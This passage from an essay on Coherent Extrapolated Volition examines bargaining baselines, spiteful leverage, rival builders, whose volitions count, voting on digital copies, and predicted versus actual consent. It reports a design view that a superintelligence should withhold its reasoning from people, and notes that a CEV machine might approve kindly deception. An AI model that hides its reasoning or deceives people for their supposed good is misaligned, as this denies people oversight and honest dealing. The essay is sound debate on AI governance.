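Two adjustments limit strategic behavior. The machine removes extrapolated people's concern about the check, so that the threat of a veto doesn't shape what they want. It also makes the contributors disregard the possibility that the fallback would suit them better, so that they reject only outcomes too horrible to allow.

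Yudkowsky sees some poetic justice in the fallback, because if acting unilaterally is acceptable, those who would do it can't complain when the builders unilaterally leave that part of them out. When people say that fairness requires running the fallback whether or not the contributors like it, he replies that the builders' own power "may not be used against us."

The veto may protect artificial people, but it also makes being a contributor valuable. The earlier group valued the shared design at 60 because the group had an even chance of vindication. If it expects the contributors to reject any outcome that vindicates it, and expects the fallback to be no better for it than losing, CEV is worth only 20 to it. If it had enough weight among the contributors to prevent the veto, CEV would again be worth 60 to it. The group should therefore be willing to go to great lengths to gain that weight,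 whether by funding the project, infiltrating it or threatening it.

Buying a place among the contributors should be somewhat less tempting because their extrapolated selves cast the vote, and those selves might not vote as today's buyer wants. Yudkowsky suggests weighting contributors by a mix of what they actually did, what they could reasonably have expected to accomplish, and how much they did of what they could have done. A billionaire who wrote a large check would do well on the first measure, and a volunteer who gave up everything would do well on the last. Rival groups would therefore still have good reason to argue about the mix before the machine ran.

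### Rewarding spite

Yudkowsky also hopes that bargaining among volitions will protect minorities. He borrows Bostrom's "parliamentary model" for weighing rival ethical theories, in which each theory has delegates who can use most of their limited influence on the question they care about most. If the delegates represented people instead, a small group that cares intensely about one issue could prevail on it while giving way on others.

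What the delegates can demand depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Bostrom's original version uses a random-dictator baseline, in which a lottery with equal odds picks one delegate to decide everything. Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, objected that this baseline gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to harm others.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone but themselves, and the others rate this hell at −100 and a good future at +1. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to the others. They would be better off giving the 1 percent the entire future in return for a promise not to hurt anyone, an outcome worth 0.

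Fewer spiteful people could still extract a great deal. If value rises in proportion to the resources people keep, the same numbers give these results:

| Share of people who would create the hell | Value of the lottery to the others | Most of the future the others would give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1% | −0.01 | All of it |

People who were merely selfish, and would leave the others with nothing if they won, could extract only a share of the resources roughly equal to their share of the population. Cederborg contrasts them with Steve, who wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in return for extra resources. The more hateful Steve is, the more he gets. In another example, fanatics believe that an AI that spares heretics is unethical. Half the heretics are willing to convert, so they save themselves by voting for a deal under which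 the AI hurts the other half.

One reply is that human preferences have limits, so no outcome is bad enough to give a small minority this much leverage. On that view, the argument resembles "Pascal's mugging," in which a minute chance of an immense harm determines a decision. Cederborg answers that one in a hundred is not a minute chance, and that a superintelligence trying to horrify a particular person could devise something far worse than that person can imagine. The minority's leverage depends on how much worse than nothing an outcome can be, compared with how much better than nothing a good future is. Yudkowsky's ratio of 100 to 1 is only an illustration, but a ratio of 10 to 1 would still let the 1 percent demand about 11 percent of the future.

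The objection applies to a version of CEV that uses this lottery as the starting point for bargaining. The 2004 coherence rules would probably block wishes to harm people, but Yudkowsky came to doubt those rules, and a process that must decide contested questions needs some method for doing so.

Limiting delegates' threats to make one another worse off than under the lottery would not help, since the lottery already includes the hell. A more promising method is to bargain twice. The delegates would first bargain as if failure meant that everyone died, setting aside people's wishes about one another's lives. The result would be the baseline for a second bargain that counted all their wishes. Cederborg proposes that, throughout, the machine should count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it.

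This rule would take away the fanatics' leverage, but it would also give them a reason to oppose the project, because it ignores the wish they care about most. That still looks like the better risk to take, since a scattered 1 percent would probably have little chance of winning a real fight, while the random-dictator baseline gives them a chance to control the future without fighting. The judgment changes if some of them run a leading AI project.

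People may fear one another's volitions even without spite. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether the fragility of human values makes other humans a threat, as well as AIs. If an AI whose values differ slightly from yours could produce a future you find worthless, a neighbor's extrapolated values might do the same. *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason to take this worry seriously. People with different values can agree on a lot while they still need the same useful things, but their agreement will probably break down once technology lets them pursue their exact goals. For example, a life optimized for pleasure might become uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left, and someone who values satisfied preferences would not recognize that as a good life.

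The universe may be large enough for both kinds of life. That would satisfy people who care mainly about how their own lives go, but not someone who thinks a galaxy full of blissful, empty minds is a terrible waste.

### Doubting the builder

Rivals could agree on everything discussed so far and still fight over whose AI to switch on. Bostrom notes that people may doubt whether somebody else's AI will work as advertised, even if its builders say it will carry out humanity's CEV.

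Suppose two groups both want to run CEV. Each values a working version at 60 and a failure at −100, and each gives its own code a 0.9 chance of working and its rival's a 0.6 chance. To each group, a launch by the rival is worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4, and its own launch is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44. If fighting reduces the value of either outcome by 10, each group would fight if its chance of winning were above about 0.21. Their goals are identical, so a better compromise over values would not remove this reason to fight. They need a test that both trust, and Bostrom says they should look for a more reliable way of finding out who is right than armed conflict. If the test led both groups to conclude that the two programs were equally likely to work, neither would gain by fighting.

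Testing the code wouldn't settle doubts about the builders' motives. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tries to answer that worry in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of powerful AI, but he doesn't expect one, so he thinks a small group will probably have to act. He says this group must not decide how the future goes, but should remove the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that allows for moral growth. In his view, it shouldn't matter who the builders are if they do their job correctly.

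Soares is fairly confident that the people who solve alignment would hand over power. The serious alignment researchers he knows take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted, and he thinks that people able to solve the technical problem are also more likely to see why they shouldn't impose their own values. A government with no friends among those researchers has little reason to rely on his judgment. Soares avoids mentioning CEV in his main argument because he finds that people often take such plans for the program of one more political faction.

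A commenter on the post rejects the idea that builders can keep their own preferences out of the result. There are many ways to extrapolate the same people, and they may produce different results. Whoever chooses among them must use some standard, which is itself a preference. The commenter doesn't think this is a disaster, since many of the methods might be about equally good, but thinks some would be bad. Another participant replies that morality may be more like the rules of chess, which two players can be wrong about while still discussing the same game. Even if so, the builders could still be wrong about the rules.

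In a footnote, Soares guesses that running CEV on himself alone would give the same or nearly the same result as running it on all of humanity, perhaps because his own extrapolated volition would choose to run everyone's. If so, he would give up almost nothing by building the version that counts everyone and letting his rivals inspect it, though his rivals have much more to lose if the guess is wrong.

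## Whose volition should count, and what would make the choice fair and legitimate?

If Soares is right that his own extrapolated volition would choose to run everyone's, it hardly matters whose volition the machine starts with. Otherwise, the choice of whose volitions to extrapolate could determine who has a say in the future and who has to rely on other people's kindness.

### Starting with living adults

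Bostrom points out that the answer "everybody" leaves open whether to count fetuses, people with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, the more intelligent animals, digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers) and extraterrestrials. It also leaves open whether someone whose brain halves have been surgically separated should get a separate weight for each half, and whether each weight should equal a whole person's.

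One option he suggests is to start with the adults alive when the AI is built and let their extrapolated volition decide whether to widen the base. He expects borderline cases such as fetuses to make little difference because they are relatively few. Children are a much larger omission. Seth Baum writes in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Baum thinks leaving children out may matter little if their parents have a say, but he notes that young people differ from their elders on some questions, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people.

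The machine will protect animals outside the base if the people inside it want animals to be safe. Bostrom worries that if only some of them want this, an "ungenerous blocking vote" could leave animals and digital minds unprotected, because under Yudkowsky's original rules the machine acts only where extrapolated people broadly agree. To use invented numbers, if the machine required 80 percent agreement and 70 percent of extrapolated humanity would forbid people to own digital minds, the machine would not impose the ban and people could go on owning them.

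On Arbital, Yudkowsky is more hopeful about animals. He doubts that most people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence can supply whatever they want, so a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent the harm. An animal-rights activist would then not need to seize control of the process. This argument assumes that people can concentrate their influence on what they care about most, as in the parliamentary model. The argument is also less reassuring for digital minds, whose work might be valuable to their owners.

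Bostrom also considers an AI whose goal is to do whatever is morally right. Its designers would not have to choose a base, so they could not make it too narrow or too wide. But philosophers have never agreed on what "morally right" means, and a bad definition could lead to terrible results. The Taliban member and the Humanist could each hope that the AI would find their own views correct, but the one whose views it rejected would have no share of influence over what it did.

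### Those who cannot protest

Yudkowsky would count all living humans, and he gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals:

- You might be wrong to think that they matter so much. If you are right, extrapolated humans will realize it and act accordingly.
- Extrapolated animals might want very strange things. He imagines them outvoting humanity and choosing to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.
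- Some people don't care about animals. Those who do should spend part of their own influence on protecting them, instead of having the programmers decide the matter in their favor beforehand.

He notices that the project's contributors could also use the first two reasons to exclude the rest of humanity. They could argue that including everyone might be a mistake, that their own extrapolated volitions could always add other people later, and that those people might want something horrible. The third reason is different because it concerns keeping the peace. Other people can object to the project or withdraw their support, whereas animals do not sponsor it and will not get angry about being left out.

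The same reasoning excludes intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, who are not here to complain and whose wishes might be as alien as a wasp's. The case for excluding the dead is weaker, since their wishes probably resemble ours and some of them contributed to the human project. But "the people who are still alive" is a simple group to agree on, and Yudkowsky remarks that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us." Extrapolated humanity could still include Szilard if it thought that was right.

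Yudkowsky counts the volition of very young children, uncontacted tribes and frozen patients awaiting revival, even though they, like the dead, can't rebuke anyone. He says ignoring powerless living people seems much more like being a jerk than ignoring the dead does. These groups will be present in the future the machine shapes, their relatives might take offense if they were excluded, and including them keeps the boundary of who counts simple.

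Two of these reasons also apply to a young chimpanzee, since it may well be alive in that future and plenty of people would take offense on its behalf. The remaining reasons are that the boundary is simple and that ignoring a powerless human feels worse than ignoring a powerless animal. That feeling may be correct, but it is a moral judgment about who matters, and the programmers would be building it in beforehand.

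A base designed only to prevent conflict would give a nuclear-armed government a great deal of weight and an uncontacted tribe none. Giving the tribe equal weight requires an appeal to fairness, and once fairness is a reason, it is hard to see why it should apply only to humans. Preventing conflict and being fair both favor including the weak when they have powerful friends, as babies do. The two aims conflict most over digital minds that do not exist yet, which have few friends and cannot object when the programmers choose. Counting only living humans is easier to defend as a truce among those able to fight than as a judgment about whose interests count, but a truce does not guarantee that anyone will ever include the beings it leaves out.

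### Counting every sentient being

Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that CEV should include every sentient being from the start, meaning every being with good or bad experiences. The argument starts from two alternatives, extrapolating only the volition of the winning laboratory's chief executive or only that of men. Few people would accept the men-only version if they could have one that counted everybody. Men with enough time to think might well decide to treat women as equals, but relying on that would expose women to a needless risk. Moret thinks human-only CEV exposes animals and digital minds to the same kind of risk.

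The risk is probably greater for nonhuman sentient beings, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves. Moret points to factory farming as evidence. If men had kept women in similar conditions, the men-only proposal would look far more dangerous. The amount of suffering could also be enormous. Settlers might spread wild animals and their suffering to other planets, and a superintelligence might create vast numbers of suffering minds in its simulations or among its own subprograms. Moret concludes that even a small chance of suffering on this scale is a very strong reason to include all sentient beings, although other considerations could outweigh it.

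Moret replies to Yudkowsky's point that we could be wrong about animals by arguing that any real chance that a being can suffer is enough to include it. That is a good reason to care about a squirrel's welfare, but a weaker reason to count its volition. A squirrel that had considered every moral argument would be an immense "distance" from any actual squirrel, in Yudkowsky's sense. Moret answers that humans cannot work out their own extrapolated volitions either. Still, the further the extrapolation goes, the more its result probably depends on the programmers' method, which gives rival groups more to fight over.

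Moret's proposal also changes who has a motive to fight. People who think human-only CEV risks astronomical suffering have a strong reason to oppose it. But many more people would probably resist a design in which humans were a small minority, so the wider base would likely lead to more conflict, even if it is more just.

### Votes that can be copied

Counting digital minds would make the number of votes easy to change. Moret considers a machine that tries to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts. It could succeed by creating a huge number of easily pleased digital minds, whose wishes would outweigh everyone else's. Moret would instead have the machine count only those who exist when it acts. Their extrapolated volitions, informed by the knowledge that any new minds would have a say afterward, would determine which ones to create.

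This limits what the machine may create, but not what people do before they switch it on. If 8 billion people had equal votes, one person could gain a majority by making 8 billion digital copies of himself. Baum sees no comfortable answer. Denying AIs a vote merely because they would win resembles apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the Black majority, but giving them a vote could hand them control.

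All the copies of a person could share one vote. This seems fair when the copies are first made, but less fair after they have lived apart for 20 years and come to disagree about most things. The programmers would have to decide how different two copies must be before each deserves a full vote, and anyone planning to make copies would have a strong interest in that decision.

People can also manipulate the count without digital minds. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that they could bias an AI by changing the values of the society it learns from. A summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum works, mentions fertility policy and genocide as extreme methods. If the AI gives equal weight to everyone alive at launch, a group can increase its share by killing its opponents first, so the rule creates a direct motive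 to fight.

One remedy would be to count everyone who was alive on a fixed past date, including those who have died since. New births and copies would then add no votes, and killing people would remove none, as long as the machine could still work out what the dead would have wanted. This is a practical reason to count at least the recently dead, whom Arbital's boundary leaves out.

### Measuring and combining views

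Baum divides the designers' task into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that the designers cannot leave these choices to the AI, because the initial setup determines how the process will reconsider them. Moret makes a similar point, quoting the philosopher Iason Gabriel that "there is no way to 'bracket out' normative questions altogether." Yudkowsky suggests that the majority could extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round, much as American women won the vote when men voted to give it to them. Women's suffrage shows that people who hold power sometimes share it, but also that women had to wait until men chose to do so.

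Measuring people's views is hard because they are inconsistent. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that followed her view of how people ought to drive would save energy. The problem also arises for choices about the distant future. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses relative to present ones, in which the measured discount rates ran from −6 percent to infinity. At −6 percent a year, a loss ten years away counts almost twice as much as the same loss today, and at infinity it counts for nothing.

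CEV is meant to resolve such contradictions by idealizing people, but Baum doubts that idealized views are always better. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the conclusion that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum assumes that Benatar did not want this before he thought it through. It is also not obvious that people should reflect together. Yudkowsky expects that doing so would make them nicer, but groups are also prone to conformity and to favoring their own members. A faction that expects its members to yield to social pressure would have reason to prefer that each person reflect alone.

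Even if a machine could measure each person's volition perfectly, it would still have to combine the results. Suppose three people rank three options. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no option beats both of the others. If the machine compares two options and then sets the winner against the third, the option left until last will win, so the programmer who chooses the order also chooses the outcome.

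Weighing people's preferences by strength, as Yudkowsky proposes, can break the deadlock, but it requires a way to compare strength between people. Baum notes that many people hold sacred values that they refuse to trade for anything. If two such values conflict, both sides' preferences are in effect infinitely strong. The designers could cap the strength of preferences, but that would misrepresent the people with sacred values, who may be among the most willing to fight. Choices like these could favor one side, and a faction might work out which side they favor.

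### A bill of rights

An equal vote does little for people who are always outvoted. Christian Rovner, who put questions to Yudkowsky about the 2004 essay, was troubled that CEV would let a large majority coerce a minority. Yudkowsky replied that a machine can learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, and asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of such a right to have power over him. "Not over me, but over themselves," answered Rovner, a libertarian who did not see how leaving people alone could count as imposing anything on them.

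Yudkowsky uses infants to argue that following each individual's volition separately could go wrong. A machine that did this would have to follow a six-month-old's volition, and a six-month-old may have no wish to become an adult human. The machine might develop the child into some strange super-infant while the parents wept. Yudkowsky believes most people would want to prevent this, but a purely individual process could not take their wishes into account. He admits that future generations might side with the infant.

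He also admits that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to build a process that allows coercion. He returns to his argument that a collective process can turn itself into an individual one but not the reverse. That is a good argument for caution from the majority's point of view, but it is much weaker for a permanent minority of 5 percent, because only the majority can make the change.

Yudkowsky guesses that the successor to CEV will have a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds every later system. He will not write it himself, partly because he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He also thinks writing it would amount to taking over the world, because the programmers would be making a decision that belongs to humanity. He rejects giving extra weight to wise and kind people for a similar reason, because programmers who defined wisdom would be taking over the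 world by proxy. He also asks why, if even the wisest people need extrapolating, we shouldn't extrapolate everyone.

Yudkowsky's phrase "taking over the world" seems too strong for a short list of prohibitions. A ban on torture excludes only a small part of what humanity might choose, and his coherence rules require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. His better argument is that every faction has its own list, so al-Qaeda's programmers could also claim to be ruling out only a few intolerable things.

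In "Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws," Kazeev and Phan (2026) defend fixed limits that even extrapolated humanity could not remove. They want AI to be competent within the bounds of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Their AI would not deceive people even if idealized humanity approved of some kindly deception, whereas a CEV machine would. They argue that a fair process can still produce bad norms, as when majorities have voted to exclude minorities, and that their limits should be widely acceptable because almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate beliefs, honest dealing and predictable rules.

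These limits would probably cause less conflict than a list of moral rights, but they also protect less. An honest, competent and law-abiding AI could still serve a majority that had made it legal to own digital minds. Some people would fight against a rule strong enough to prevent that.

### Predicted consent and actual consent

Yudkowsky does not trust humans to speak for one another, because they are bad at extrapolating one another and too eager to run other people's lives for those people's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks other people should treat Fred's answer as final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. He says different precautions apply to a machine.

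A superintelligence might extrapolate people's volition well, but predicting that people would consent is different from getting their consent. A surgeon who operates on a patient after she has refused acts without her consent, even if he knows she would agree if she understood the operation better. CEV would treat everyone this way, including people who had never heard of it.

Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. But an equal vote within the extrapolation would give people no say in whether to run it, and he concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He also says it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for a particular choice CEV made, since it might be one that no individual intended.

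Yudkowsky writes that CEV has no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his mind if its result conflicted with his views. He thinks of it as emergency first aid for a civilization that should go on making up its own mind, and he expects direct voting to take over once people know enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, he wants a CEV that will "shut up and help." He guesses that it would harm people if the machine argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they might stop thinking for themselves.

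Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue for almost the opposite in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They criticize AI that treats the rest of the world as something to predict rather than as participants who respond. In a working legal order, they say, the people affected by a decision can contribute what they know, contest the outcome and demand reasons. A machine that doesn't let people do this lacks legitimacy even when its predictions are correct, and people who regard an arrangement as illegitimate resist it, evade it or withdraw.

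Nobody could resist the superintelligence Yudkowsky describes once it was launched, so people who objected to it would have to act beforehand, while sabotage or war might still work. A superintelligence that didn't explain itself would therefore give them a reason to fight early. Yudkowsky could reply that extrapolated humanity may well choose courts, appeals and published reasons, and that CEV would then provide them. But people who distrust the extrapolation would have only the builders' word that this would happen.

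The builders could instead let people contest the design before launch. Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing each version of their limits with the reasons for it, and inviting challenges from affected communities, researchers and regulators. The builders of a CEV could do the same for the extrapolation base, the meaning of "knew more" and the method of combining volitions. They could even hold a referendum. This would turn some predicted consent into actual consent, but it would also reopen the haggling that equal weights were meant to avoid. Some people would still refuse, and the builders would have to decide whether to go ahead without their consent.
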